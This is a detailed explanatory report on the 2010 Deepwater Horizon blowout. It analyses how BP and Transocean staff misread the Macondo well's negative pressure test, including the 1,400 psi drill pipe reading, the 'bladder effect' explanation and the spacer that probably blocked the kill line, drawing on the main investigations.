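# Deepwater Horizon's misread negative pressure test and the Macondo well's cost pressure

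## The Macondo well, the negative pressure test and who decided its result

The Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on the evening of 20 April 2010 after oil and gas came up through the well beneath it and caught fire. Eleven men died and at least seventeen other people were injured. The rig burned until the morning of 22 April, then capsized and sank, breaking the pipe that joined it to the seabed. Oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days, until engineers capped the well on 15 July, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). BP, the British oil company, had designed the well, called Macondo, and held most of the lease. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed most of its crew.

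About two hours before the first explosion, BP's managers on the rig and the Transocean crew finished testing whether the well was sealed. One gauge showed 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), where a sealed well would have shown zero. They discussed the reading, settled on an explanation and went on with the work.

### What holds the oil back

By 20 April the drilling was over. The remaining work was to shoot holes through the steel pipe at the level of the oil and fit equipment to collect it, which needed only a smaller, cheaper rig. BP therefore planned to close the well, send the Horizon to its next job and bring another rig to Macondo later, a procedure the industry calls temporary abandonment. The fullest account of it is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by a legal team under Fred Bartlit for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

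The oil lay more than 13,000 feet below the seabed, under great pressure, and three barriers could keep it there. Crews rely on one of them, drilling mud, while they drill. This heavy fluid fills the well and the riser, the wide pipe that runs about 5,000 feet from the seabed up to the rig. If the mud's pressure is higher than that of the oil and gas, the well is overbalanced. If it is lower, the well is underbalanced, and oil and gas will flow in unless something solid blocks them. An unwanted inflow is called a kick, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. But mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and drains away into it. Near the bottom of Macondo, the range of safe mud weights had become so narrow that BP stopped drilling on 9 April at 18,360 feet below sea level, some 1,300 feet short of its target.

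Cement was to replace the mud in holding back the oil and gas. The crew lowered a last string of steel pipe, the production casing, to the bottom of the hole, and on 19 April the contractor Halliburton pumped cement down through it. The cement had to fill the space between the casing and the rock, and the lowest stretch of the casing, which drillers call the shoe track. Nobody can see whether cement 13,000 feet under the seabed has filled these spaces. A 2007 study by the US regulator found that cementing was the most common contributing factor in offshore blowouts between 1992 and 2006. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) cites this finding as a reason never to assume that a cement job has worked.

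The blowout preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed, more than five storeys tall, through which everything entering the well passes. Some of its parts close around the drill pipe, which the crew lowers from the rig into the well. One of these, the annular preventer, is a thick rubber ring that shuts off the well from the riser above. The blind shear ram can cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. In ordinary use, somebody on the rig has to notice the kick and press a button, and the rams then take forty seconds to a minute to close. Gas also swells as it rises, so ten barrels of it at 5,000 feet can become more than a thousand at the surface. Closing the preventer does not stop gas that is already above it. Bartlit's team concluded that even a perfectly functioning preventer could not have stopped the explosions on 20 April, because the crew reacted only after oil and gas had entered the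 riser.

### The pressure that BP planned to remove

How hard a column of fluid presses on whatever lies beneath it depends on its density and its height. In oilfield units:

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × height (feet)

The factor 0.052 only converts units. A column one foot high with a base of one square inch has a volume of 12 cubic inches, a US gallon is 231 cubic inches, and 12 divided by 231 is about 0.052. The column's width does not affect the pressure, so seawater filling a drill pipe a few inches across exerts the same pressure at its base as open sea of the same depth.

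BP's plan was to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet. Seawater weighs 8.6 pounds per gallon. For the mud, the most useful figure is 14.0 pounds per gallon, which the BP drilling engineer Brian Morel used in an email of 8 April. Over 8,367 feet, mud of that density exerts 0.052 × 14.0 × 8,367, or about 6,091 psi. Seawater exerts about 3,742 psi. The exchange therefore takes roughly 2,350 psi off the bottom of the well. Morel's instructions to the rig on the morning of 20 April contained the same number: the US Chemical Safety Board quotes them as calling for a "2350 psi differential". BP's engineers had evidently done this sum with this density. (The mud that stayed outside the casing after the cement job was slightly heavier, at 14.17 pounds per gallon. With that figure the loss comes to about 2,420 psi.)

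A column of 14.0-pound mud down to 18,360 feet would press on the bottom with about 13,400 psi, and exchanging some of the mud for seawater reduced that to about 11,000. The pressure of the oil and gas lay between the two, since the mud had been holding them back and the lighter column, as it turned out, could not. After the exchange, the cement would have to hold back the pressure that the column no longer balanced.

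Another plug in the well could have made this less dangerous, but BP's unusual plan was to remove the mud from the upper part of the well, and then from the whole riser, before setting it. BP wanted the Horizon to fit a lockdown sleeve, which fixes the top of the casing in place, before the rig left. Fitting the sleeve took 100,000 pounds of downward force, and the engineers decided to get this by hanging some 3,000 feet of pipe below it. To make room for the pipe, they moved the uppermost cement plug down to about 3,000 feet below the seabed, although regulations placed it no more than 1,000 feet below. They also wanted the plug to harden in seawater, which meant removing the mud first. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, approved the deep plug in less than 90 minutes.

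Bartlit's team judged that BP had added risk for no good reason. On two other wells BP had used drill collars, a heavier kind of pipe, which let it set the plug only 1,500 to 1,600 feet down. It had also set plugs in mud before. BP disputes the finding and maintains that the procedure was necessary in the circumstances. Nobody disputes the sequence of work, which would leave the cement at the bottom as the only physical barrier in the well while the crew emptied the riser. The blowout preventer would be a backup only if someone closed it in time.

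### How the negative pressure test works

The crew ran three kinds of test on 20 April, and only one of them could show whether that cement held.

In the early morning the crew tested the seal assembly, the ring of seals at the top of the casing. They lowered a packer, a kind of temporary stopper, to just below the seals, closed the blowout preventer above, and pumped fluid into the small space between the two to see whether it held pressure. It held both times they tried, but the test checked nothing below the packer.

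Between 10:30 and noon the crew ran a positive pressure test. They closed the blowout preventer over the well and pumped in fluid, first to 250 psi for five minutes and then to 2,700 psi for thirty. The pressure held both times. A positive test checks whether fluid leaks out through the casing or the seals. It does not test the shoe track, because a plug left over from the cement job sits on top and shields it from the pressure. It also pushes outward, whereas the danger at the bottom came from oil and gas pushing in. In 2010, US regulations required the positive test but not a negative one.

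The negative pressure test works the other way round. The crew lowers the pressure in the well on purpose until it is underbalanced, and then waits to see whether anything comes in. At Macondo the steps were these:

1. The crew lowers the drill pipe to 8,367 feet.
2. They pump spacer down it, a fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart, and then seawater. The two fluids push the mud up the casing, through the blowout preventer and into the riser.
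3. When all the mud and spacer should be above the preventer, they close the annular preventer around the drill pipe. The heavy fluid in the riser now rests on the closed rubber ring and no longer presses on the well. What presses on the well is the seawater in the drill pipe.
4. They open a valve at the top of the drill pipe and bleed it off, which means letting fluid out until the gauge shows zero.
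5. They close the valve and watch the gauge, or leave it open and watch for flow.

In a sound well, any pressure left over from pumping disappears when the crew bleeds it off, and it does not come back. So after the crew has bled the pressure to zero, the test passes only if, for a sustained period, there is no build-up while the well is shut in and no flow while it is open. If pressure returns, something outside the well is supplying it. The 2,350 psi in Morel's note was the amount of pressure the test would remove, and the reading to look for on the gauge was zero.

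A successful test has to meet both the flow and the pressure criteria, but BP's people seem to have considered only flow. In interviews after the accident, Morel and both of BP's managers on the rig described a successful test in terms of "flow or no-flow".

The crew can also watch the test on the kill line, a separate narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. With the valves open, the drill pipe and the kill line lead into the same closed space, so their gauges should agree. Bartlit's team compared the pipes to two straws in one glass of water. On 20 April the drill pipe gauge read 1,400 psi and the kill line gauge read zero, and the men on the rig relied on the kill line reading.

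A negative pressure test "fails" when it finds a leak. This is a good time to find one because the blowout preventer is already closed, only part of the mud is gone, and the crew can pump mud back in. The test simulates, under controlled conditions, the state the well will be in after the rig leaves.

For a while BP's plans did not provide for this rehearsal. Morel's draft of 12 April contained no negative test, and Ronnie Sepulvado, one of BP's regular managers on the rig, had to tell him to add one. Morel's version of 14 April put the test after the uppermost plug, where it would have checked the plug but not the cement at the bottom. On 15 April he moved it ahead of the plug. The engineers later realised that their planned method, with light oil in the kill line, would not lower the pressure as much as emptying the well of mud to 8,367 feet, and they proposed two tests. On the day, John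 Guide, who ran the Macondo operation for BP from Houston, decided on a single test partway through the replacement of the mud. Guide has since said that there was never a plan for more than one.

### A cement job already in doubt

There were reasons to expect trouble with the cement before the negative pressure test. In early April, drilling mud had leaked into the fragile rock at the bottom of the well. To avoid cracking the rock again, BP's engineers planned what Bartlit's team calls a "finesse" job, with a low total volume of cement, which left less margin for error.

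The cement mix was also suspect. Halliburton used foamed cement, which contains nitrogen bubbles that must stay evenly spread until the cement sets. Its laboratory tested the mix's stability twice in February and twice in April. Both February tests and the 13 April test pointed to an unstable mix. The laboratory then repeated the test after conditioning the cement for longer, and Halliburton went ahead. In the view of Bartlit's team, Halliburton did not have solid evidence that the foam would be stable. Halliburton maintains that its staff ran the 13 April test improperly, so the result is meaningless.

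The float collar, a fitting near the bottom of the casing, contains one-way valves. A small tube props them open while the crew lowers the casing. The crew then pumps mud to push the tube out, after which the valves should close against any flow from below. Drillers call this converting the collar. The crew had trouble converting the collar at Macondo, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that it never converted, that the attempt broke open the shoe track, and that the cement went out through the breach and ended up in the wrong place.

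Bartlit's team held that the unstable foam cement could have been a major cause of the failure. The court agreed that the cement was unstable but found that this did not cause the blowout. Both agree that the cement did not seal off the oil and gas, which is the point that matters for the test.

Physical evidence showed that the oil and gas had come up inside the casing, most likely through the shoe track, and so past the cement that only the negative pressure test could check. In October 2010 a crew on another rig shot holes through the casing, about 9,180 feet down, to find out what was in the space outside it. If gas had come up that way, heavy mud inside the casing would have poured out through the holes and the pressure would have dropped sharply. The pressure fell only from 250 to 143 psi, and samples from outside the casing weighed 13.0 to 14.3 pounds per gallon, the weight of drilling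 mud. Halliburton continued to argue that the oil and gas had come up the outside.

### Who could accept the result or stop the work

Of the 126 people on the rig, seven worked for BP. BP's senior representatives were the two well site leaders, who each worked a twelve-hour shift. Robert Kaluza had the day shift on 20 April. He was temporarily replacing Sepulvado, who had served on the Horizon since 2001 and had left early for a training course. Donald Vidrine took over from Kaluza around six in the evening, during the test. Both men were in the drill shack, the small control room on the drill floor, when the crew discussed the 1,400 psi reading. Lee Lambert, who was training to become a well site leader, was also there. He had no say in the result but later testified about the conversation.

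Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer in BP's Houston office, had designed the well with Morel. He had been on holiday while his colleagues settled the final procedure, and he rang Kaluza that afternoon to ask about it. Shortly before nine, about an hour after the test, he spoke to Vidrine with the rig's data on his screen. He could have questioned the result, but BP's rules did not require the well site leaders to get approval from him or anyone else on shore before moving on to the next step.

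Jason Anderson, a Transocean toolpusher, supervised the drilling crew and came on with the night shift. According to the BP witnesses, he explained the pressure as a harmless "bladder effect" of the mud in the riser. Dewey Revette, the driller on duty, operated the pumps and valves and monitored the well. Both men died that night. Their superiors were Randy Ezell, the senior toolpusher, and Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's manager in charge of the rig. Ezell has said that he left the drill shack before the pressure reached 1,400 psi.

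Experts and witnesses questioned by Bartlit's team agreed that, by industry practice, the well site leader makes the final decision on whether a negative test has passed. At Macondo, the well site leaders worked for BP. There was also wide agreement that the drilling crew has some part in reading the test and may stop the work if it sees a danger. Transocean's crew did not use that authority.

The companies have fought over how much blame goes with a veto. Transocean argues that its crew were tradesmen, not engineers, and that nobody could expect them to interpret a complicated result. Bartlit's team was unconvinced, because a negative test amounts to underbalancing a well and watching for a kick, and Transocean trained its crews to recognise kicks while drilling, which is harder. The team believed the group reached its verdict together, after a long discussion in which the wish for agreement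 probably blurred whose decision it was.

### The investigations and what each could see

At least seven bodies have investigated the accident, and some had a stake in the findings. BP and Transocean were defending themselves. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, which ran one inquiry with the Coast Guard, had approved BP's plan under its earlier name.

| Investigation | Who ran it | What it had to work with |
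|---|---|---|
| BP's internal inquiry, September 2010 | BP | Its own staff and records; interviews with Kaluza and Vidrine soon after the blowout |
| Transocean's internal inquiry | Transocean | Its own staff and records |
| Joint Investigation, hearings from May 2010 | US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator | Testimony from witnesses at hearings |
| Examination of the blowout preventer, March 2011 | Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian engineering firm, for the US government | The preventer itself, which BP raised in September 2010 |
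| National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, January and February 2011 | A commission that President Obama appointed; Bartlit led the work on causes | Voluntary interviews, company documents, rig data and BP's interview notes; no power to compel anyone |
| US Chemical Safety Board, from June 2014 | A federal agency that investigates industrial accidents | Company documents, hearing transcripts and trial exhibits |
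| US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, September 2014 | Judge Carl Barbier, without a jury | Evidence from a trial of February to April 2013, in which the companies contested one another's accounts |

Bartlit's team wrote that its lack of subpoena power "did not meaningfully hinder" the work, which seems generous. Halliburton declined to produce a witness to support its claim about the 13 April cement test, and a subpoena would have helped there. Kaluza and Vidrine, the well site leaders who had the final say, also declined to talk. One cited his health and the other his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, which a subpoena cannot override. Bartlit's team had to rely mainly on notes taken by BP's own investigators for what the two men thought.

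## What the gauges recorded on 20 April 2010

Two computer systems recorded data from the Deepwater Horizon's instruments. Transocean's Hitec system stored its data on the rig, and the data sank with it. Halliburton's Sperry-Sun system sent its data to shore in real time, so only its log survives. Sperry-Sun took its pressure readings from Transocean's sensors, so the men in the drill shack could see the same pressures on either system.

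The record of fluid volumes is much worse. According to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), the flow data are unreliable from about 4:00 to 5:50 p.m., while the crew was cleaning the small tank used to track fluid coming out of the well. Most of the fluid came back during that time, so the barrel counts come largely from witnesses' memories.

The table follows the *Chief Counsel's Report* of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The clock times and a few values missing from that report come from BP. A barrel is 42 US gallons.

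| Time (p.m.) | What the crew did | Drill pipe (psi) | Kill line (psi) | Fluid returned | What a sound, properly prepared well would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:54 | Stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer | 2,325 | 1,250 | None | About 1,610 on the drill pipe |
| 4:55 | Bled the drill pipe to match the kill line | 1,250 | 1,250 | Unclear | The same |
| 4:57 | Opened the kill line to the well | 1,400 | 645 | None | 1,250 on both |
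| 4:58 | First bleed, through the drill pipe | 260 | 0 | About 23 barrels, disputed | Zero, after a few barrels |
| 4:59 to 5:05 | Closed the drill pipe | Rose to 1,262 | Closed | None | Zero |
| About 5:10 | Tightened the preventer and refilled the riser | About 1,250 | Closed | None; 20 to 50 barrels went into the riser | A steady level in the riser |
| 5:27 to 5:52 | Second bleed, through the drill pipe | 0, then rose to 773 | Closed | 15 barrels | Zero, after three to five barrels |
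| 5:52 to 6:00 | Third bleed, through the kill line | Nearly 0 | Still flowing when closed | 3 to 15 barrels | A few barrels, then no flow |
| 6:00 to 6:35 | Watched the drill pipe | Rose to 1,400 | Closed | None | Zero |
| After 6:40 | Refilled the kill line and bled it | 1,400 | 0 | 0.8 barrels | Zero on both |
| 7:15 to 7:45 | Watched the kill line | 1,400 | 0 | None | Zero on both |
| 7:55 | Accepted the test | 1,400 | 0 | None | Zero on both |

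Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone had worked out beforehand what pressures or volumes to expect during the test, although other BP well site leaders did so routinely. Randy Ezell, the senior toolpusher, recalled that Jason Anderson had a form with expected drill pipe pressures, but no account of the test mentions anyone using it.

### Spacer in the wrong place

The crew began preparations at about 3 p.m. by pumping seawater into the kill line and two similar lines. They then closed the lines, leaving some pressure trapped in the kill line. Shortly before 4 p.m. they began pumping spacer down the drill pipe. They used 454 barrels, though 200 would normally be enough, and followed them with 352 barrels of seawater, which was supposed to push all the spacer up past the blowout preventer.

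At 4:54 the crew stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer, and the drill pipe gauge read 2,325 psi. Some pressure was normal at this point because the heavy mud and spacer in the riser pushed up on the lighter seawater in the drill pipe, as in a U-shaped tube. John Smith, an independent expert whose analysis Bartlit's team used, put the expected reading at 1,610 psi, which is 715 psi lower than the gauge showed.

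Misplaced spacer would explain the excess. The spacer weighed 16 pounds per gallon, 7.4 more than seawater, so each foot of it that replaces seawater below the preventer adds about 0.385 psi (0.052 × 7.4) to the drill pipe gauge reading. Adding 715 psi takes about 1,860 feet of spacer. Smith estimated that spacer reached at least 1,830 feet below the seabed. BP's investigators calculated that the last of the spacer had cleared the preventer by 12 feet, but their figure assumes that none of the heavy spacer sank through the lighter seawater pushing it up. Transocean estimated that about 100 barrels remained below the preventer.

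The crew next bled the drill pipe to about 1,250 psi, the same pressure as the kill line, and opened the valve between the kill line and the well. With seawater along the whole path between the two gauges (down the drill pipe to 8,367 feet, up inside the casing to the preventer and up the kill line to the rig), the pressure gained on the way down equals the pressure lost on the way up, so both gauges should have stayed at 1,250 psi. Instead, the drill pipe pressure rose to 1,400 psi and the kill line pressure fell to 645 psi.

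Spacer inside the casing would do this too, because it makes the column on the kill line's side heavier than the column in the drill pipe. A gap of 755 psi corresponds to about 1,960 feet of spacer, close to the figure from three minutes earlier. So spacer, rather than a leak in the cement, probably caused both of these first anomalies. They showed that the crew had not set up the test as planned. To fix this, the crew needed to open the annular preventer, pump more seawater until all the spacer was above it, and start again. This would have taken some time, and the crew did not do it then or later in the evening.

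### Three bleeds and three rises

Just before 5 p.m. the crew opened the drill pipe to bleed its pressure to zero, but the pressure fell only to 260 psi. One witness, at the cementing unit, reported that 23 barrels of fluid came out during this bleed, far more than the pressure drop should have released. In that morning's positive pressure test, the crew had needed only about 6.5 barrels to raise the well from zero to 2,500 psi. By the same proportion, releasing some 1,100 psi should return about three barrels, though this estimate is rough because mud and seawater do not compress equally. The crew then closed the drill pipe, and within six minutes its pressure was back at 1,262 psi.

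Taken alone, this was a failed negative test, and Smith counts it as one. But the fluid could also have come from the riser. At about ten past five the crew noticed that the level in the riser was falling, which they could see by shining a torch down it. The annular preventer was not gripping the drill pipe tightly enough, and spacer was leaking down past it into the well. The crew raised the pressure that squeezes the preventer's rubber ring shut from 1,500 to 1,900 psi and topped up the riser, and the level held.

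The riser leak may account for most of the first bleed, with fluid flowing down past the preventer and out through the drill pipe, and the volumes roughly match. Based on witness accounts, Bartlit's team estimated that 20 to 25 barrels went into refilling the riser and about 23 came out. BP estimated that about 50 barrels went in. Several accounts put the total that came out before drill pipe pressure reached zero at 60 to 65 barrels. If that total includes the 15 barrels from the second bleed, 45 to 50 came out in the earlier bleeds, close to BP's figure. On either set of numbers, the cement could have been sound up to this point.

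After the repair, that explanation no longer applied. The crew began the second bleed at 5:27 and got the drill pipe down to zero, but about 15 barrels came out, where a calculation would have predicted three to five. Then the pressure returned. The crew had closed the drill pipe with a valve that sat between the well and the pressure sensor, so the sensor could not register the pressure until they opened it. The reading then climbed to 773 psi in less than a minute. That figure probably understates the buildup. Smith thinks the pressure had been building behind the valve the whole time, and the crew started bleeding it off again at once, so nobody learned where it would have stopped. BP's chronology does not include this rise.

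Bartlit's team thinks the people running the test should have recognised at the second bleed that the well was leaking. With the preventer sealed, only oil and gas coming through the cement could explain both the extra fluid and the returning pressure. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana was a little more cautious. It found that by about 5:30 the anomalies showed that the well might be connected to the oil and gas, or at least that the crew had to start the test again.

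Shortly before six, the crew did a third bleed, this time through the kill line. Pressure in the drill pipe also fell almost to zero, so the two lines were still connected at that point. Water was still spurting from the kill line when the crew shut it. Over the next 35 minutes, pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi and stayed there. According to Bartlit's team, later analysis showed that the oil and gas would have produced about this much pressure at the rig if there had been no cement at the bottom of the well. An expert they quote called the result a "conclusive failure".

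### Thirty quiet minutes on the kill line

The men discussed the 1,400 psi and moved the test to the kill line. The crew pumped in a little seawater to make sure the line was full, then bled off 0.6 barrels, which brought the pressure to zero. When they closed the line, the pressure rose slowly to 30 psi, so they bled another 0.2 barrels and the flow stopped. They left the line open for thirty minutes from about 7:15, and nothing came out.

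The kill line read zero, which on its own would have been a pass, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. An hour earlier, bleeding the kill line had also brought the drill pipe pressure down to zero. This time the drill pipe pressure did not change. The two gauges could not both be showing the pressure of the same well. The kill line was blocked, most likely by spacer in the court's view, so its zero reading was false. BP's well site leaders accepted the test at 7:55 p.m.

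### Counting the signals

Ten readings or observations that afternoon were inconsistent with a sound well and a properly prepared test. Three pointed to a badly prepared test: the 2,325 psi reading, the pressure difference between the two lines, and the falling level in the riser. Three more came from the first bleed: the pressure did not fall to zero, too much fluid came back, and the pressure then rose to 1,262 psi. The leaking preventer could have explained these. The other four came after the crew had fixed the preventer: the 15 barrels, the rise to 773 psi, the kill line that was still flowing when the crew shut it, and the rise to 1,400 psi.

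These are the four observations that count against the cement, but they are not independent, because one leak produced them all and two of them come from pressure in the same pipe. The repetition does rule out a passing fault. The pressure came back each time the crew released it, and the last time it stayed for more than an hour. One such rise is enough to fail the negative test.

### Where the accounts differ

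The three main accounts differ very little on pressure. BP gives drill pipe pressures of 1,220, 1,350, 273 and 1,250 psi, and the corresponding figures from Bartlit's team are 1,250, 1,400, 260 and 1,262. The court generally accepted BP's data and did not go through each anomaly. Its times differ slightly from those of Bartlit's team, with the court having the crew open the kill line at about 7:07 and Bartlit's team starting the thirty-minute watch at about 7:15. Both can be right, because the crew bled the line before watching it.

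The volumes are less certain. Two witnesses reported about 25 barrels for the earlier step, when the crew lowered the drill pipe pressure from 2,325 to 1,250 psi, and BP has at times counted the 15 barrels of the second bleed as part of the 23. BP's range for the second bleed is 15 to 23 barrels. Estimates for the third run from an unremarkable three barrels to 15, which would be notable. The 15-barrel figure comes from Chris Haire, a Halliburton cementer, who placed it after the drill pipe had reached 1,400 psi. That timing does not fit the pressure record. BP's investigators also did not record their interviews or ask witnesses to check the notes.

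None of this changes the result. Even the lowest estimate for the second bleed is three times the most a sound well should have returned, and the 1,400 psi reading does not depend on anyone's memory.

### The same log after the test

At about eight the crew opened the annular preventer to replace the rest of the mud in the riser with seawater. This put the weight of the riser's mud and spacer back on the well, which became overbalanced again, and the leak stopped. The overbalance shrank as seawater replaced the heavy fluid. No instrument recorded when the well became underbalanced, but BP's computer model puts it at 8:52 and Transocean's analysis at 8:50.

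The first visible sign that the well was flowing came at 9:01, when the drill pipe pressure began to rise. It had been falling steadily, as it should while light fluid replaces heavy fluid, but it rose by about 100 psi over the next seven minutes with the pumps running at a constant rate. The crew was also emptying a tank into the return line, which hid any extra flow from the well. After allowing for the tank, BP calculated that 39 more barrels came out of the well than were pumped in between 8:58 and 9:08.

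At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps to check that the fluid coming up next was clean enough to discharge into the sea. Fluid kept flowing from the well for about a minute longer than was normal for the rig. By 9:14, with the pumps still off, the drill pipe pressure had risen by 246 psi. Joseph Keith, the Halliburton mudlogger, whose job was to watch the well data, had looked at a video feed of the return line and seen no flow.

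Bartlit's team concluded that the change at 9:01 was clearly abnormal by 9:08 and that anyone who saw it should have investigated. The court thought a competent person could have missed it, because the crew saw the data scrolling past, while investigators could study it at leisure and knew what followed. But the court found that the crew and Keith should have caught the signs between 9:08 and 9:14. Its allowance for hindsight is fair for a 100 psi drift on a moving screen, but would not excuse misreading the 1,400 psi during the test, which stayed on the gauge for 80 minutes while the men talked about it.

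From about 9:10 the returning fluid went overboard, bypassing Halliburton's flow meter. It still passed Transocean's meter, but that meter's readings were lost when the rig sank. The men could also adjust their screens, and the log does not show which ones they had open or how they interpreted the numbers.

The crew noticed something shortly before 9:30, when the kill line pressure climbed to about 800 psi, and by 9:31 they had shut down the pumps. With no pump running, the drill pipe pressure rose from 1,210 to 1,766 psi in three minutes. Every drilling expert at the trial said the crew should have checked for flow at this point and closed the well at once. Instead they opened a valve at 9:36 to bleed the pressure off. It fell to 714 psi, then rose again after they closed the valve, reaching 1,353 psi by 9:38. In BP's model, oil and gas passed the blowout preventer and entered the riser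 at about that time. The log ends at 9:49, when the rig lost power.

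## Engineering tests of the "bladder effect" and of the kill line's zero reading

Two descriptions of the bladder effect survive, both from BP employees who heard it explained on the rig. In both, the bladder is the rubber ring of the annular preventer. Lee Lambert, the trainee well site leader, testified that "heavier mud in the riser would push against the annular" and so send pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. Robert Kaluza, the day-shift well site leader, defended the idea in an email to BP's management after the blowout. He wrote that pressure "can and will build below the annular bladder", but that fluid cannot flow because the bladder stops it.

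According to the theory, the weight of the riser's mud reaches the sealed well through the ring, and the resulting pressure is harmless because no fluid follows it. Fred Bartlit's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling asked experts from across the industry about this, and all of them said that no such phenomenon exists. BP's own investigators found no evidence that it is possible. The recorded pressures and volumes also allow a direct test, and one of the numbers fits the theory better than might be expected.

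### What the riser's weight could do

*Macondo Well Incident* (2011), the investigation by the rig's owner, Transocean, includes pressure calculations by a Houston firm, Stress Engineering Services. At the wellhead, about 5,050 feet down, a column of the well's mud exerts 3,717 psi and a column of seawater 2,244 psi. The mud in the riser therefore pressed on the closed ring with about 1,470 psi more than seawater would have. John Smith, the independent expert, also allowed for the spacer in the riser and estimated that the crew should have seen 1,610 psi on the drill pipe when they closed the ring.

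These figures are close to 1,400 psi. Anyone who had done the calculation on the rig would have found that the bladder effect was about the right size to explain the reading, although no account mentions anyone doing it. The pressure's behavior after each bleed could distinguish the bladder effect from a leak, but the size of the reading could not.

To produce 1,400 psi, the ring would have to pass on nearly all of the riser's extra weight. But the crew had closed it to take that weight off the well. If a closed preventer let most of the weight through, a sound well tested this way would show well over 1,000 psi every time, and the test would be useless.

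The bladder effect would also require the rubber ring to move farther than it can. Water and mud compress very little, so pressure in a closed well rises only if something pushes more fluid in or makes the space smaller. BP calculated that a sound well should have returned about 3.5 barrels when the crew bled it from about 1,250 psi to zero. At the same ratio, restoring 1,400 psi would mean shrinking the space below the ring by about 3.9 barrels, or 22 cubic feet. The 18¾-inch opening through the wellhead, less the 5½-inch drill pipe in the middle, has an area of about 1.75 square feet, so the ring would have to slide more than 12 feet down the pipe. Rubber does give a little under load, but an inch of movement would add only roughly 10 psi.

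The bladder effect has the same problem when the crew bleeds the well. Opening the drill pipe lets fluid flow out until the pressure reaches zero. If the ring stays in place, nothing replaces that fluid and the pressure stays at zero, which is why Smith told Bartlit's team that the bleeds would have removed any bladder effect for good. If the ring sank far enough to restore the pressure, the mud above it would sink too, and the crew would see the level in the riser fall. They had been watching that level since about 5:10 p.m. After they tightened the ring and topped up the riser, the level held steady, but the pressure still came back.

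The volumes bled from the well do not fit the bladder effect either. About 15 barrels came out in the bleed that began at 5:27, some 11 more than a sound well should have returned. Pressure from the annular preventer could not have created more fluid below it. If the extra 11 barrels had come from the riser, its fluid level would have dropped by more than 30 feet, assuming the riser was about as wide as the wellhead.

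Kaluza's claim that the pressure could build without any flow conflicts with the kill line's zero reading. Pressure in a fluid acts in every direction, and the kill line opened into the same space below the ring as the drill pipe did, so a real bladder effect would have shown on both gauges. With 1,400 psi in that space and the top of the line open, seawater should have poured out at the rig. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's manager on the Horizon, explained in testimony reprinted in *Appendix G*, a collection of procedures and emails about the Macondo negative test, that with seawater in both lines, "either one would be seeing the same pressure".

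### What a leak would do

When oil and gas leak into a closed well, the pressure in the well rises and the flow slows, stopping when the well's pressure matches that of the oil and gas. The gauge at the rig then shows the difference between the pressure of the oil and gas and the pressure from the weight of the fluid in the well. A leaking well can therefore stop flowing while its valves are closed. The drill pipe pressure followed this pattern, rising for about 35 minutes after six o'clock and then levelling off at 1,400 psi.

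The 1,400 psi reading is also plausible. With seawater down to 8,367 feet and mud below, the column pressed on the bottom of the well with about 11,000 psi. Adding 1,400 psi puts the pressure of the oil and gas at about 12,400 psi, below the roughly 13,400 psi that the full column of mud had exerted against them. This rough check only shows that the reading is possible. BP's investigators also compared the reading with different routes by which fluid might have entered the well. The best match was a layer they call the M56A sand, connected to the well through both the cement outside the casing and the barriers in the shoe track. Bartlit's team relied on this finding when it wrote that the reading was about what the oil and gas would have produced with no cement at all.

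The men on the rig had two other possible explanations, pressure left over from pumping and a valve in the wrong position. The table shows what each should have produced.

| Explanation | Drill pipe | Kill line | Fluid returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking cement | Climbs back after each bleed and levels off near 1,400 psi | The same pressure, and flow if left open | More than three to five barrels, and the flow continues |
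| Pressure trapped by earlier pumping | Zero after one full bleed, and stays there | The same | Three to five barrels, once |
| Closed valve on the kill line | Shows the true state of the well | Zero, whether or not the well leaks | Almost none from the kill line |
| Bladder effect | Up to about 1,600 psi, returning only if the ring sinks | The same pressure, and flow if left open | No more than the riser loses |
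| What the crew saw after tightening the ring | 773 psi, then 1,400 psi | Spurting shortly before six; zero and no flow from 7:15 | About 15 barrels, then 3 to 15, then 0.8 |

None of the explanations accounts for both gauge readings by itself. Leaking cement fits the drill pipe pressure and the volumes, but it needs a separate fault to explain the kill line's zero reading. The bladder effect also needs that fault, and it doesn't fit the volumes.

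The drill pipe pressure was almost zero at about six o'clock and then rose to 1,400 psi with the pumps idle. If the drill pipe had been blocked, with old pressure trapped inside it, the men would have been right to trust the kill line's zero, but trapped pressure can only persist or leak away, not rise by itself.

### Why the kill line read zero

The most likely culprit is the spacer. The 454 barrels that the crew pumped were a mixture of two products called Form-A-Set and Form-A-Squeeze that were left over on the rig. Both are lost circulation materials, thick fluids that crews pump into cracked rock to plug it. (BP used them this way to avoid the cost of disposing of them on shore.)

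The mixture was also almost twice as dense as the seawater that was supposed to push it up past the preventer, so some of it probably sank. Smith noted that the industry often avoids this by using a thick spacer with no added weight.

Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a mixture as a spacer. Murry Sepulvado, another BP well site leader, told them that BP's staff on shore had supposedly tested it within hours of the suggestion. BP's investigators found no record of a test. According to testimony that BP cites, M-I SWACO, the contractor that supplied the drilling fluids, had recommended the material as suitable. But the company had written to BP that the mixture might "set up", or congeal, in small restrictions in the tools on the drill pipe. It thought this unlikely without a particular additive, and BP later concluded that such a reaction was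 improbable.

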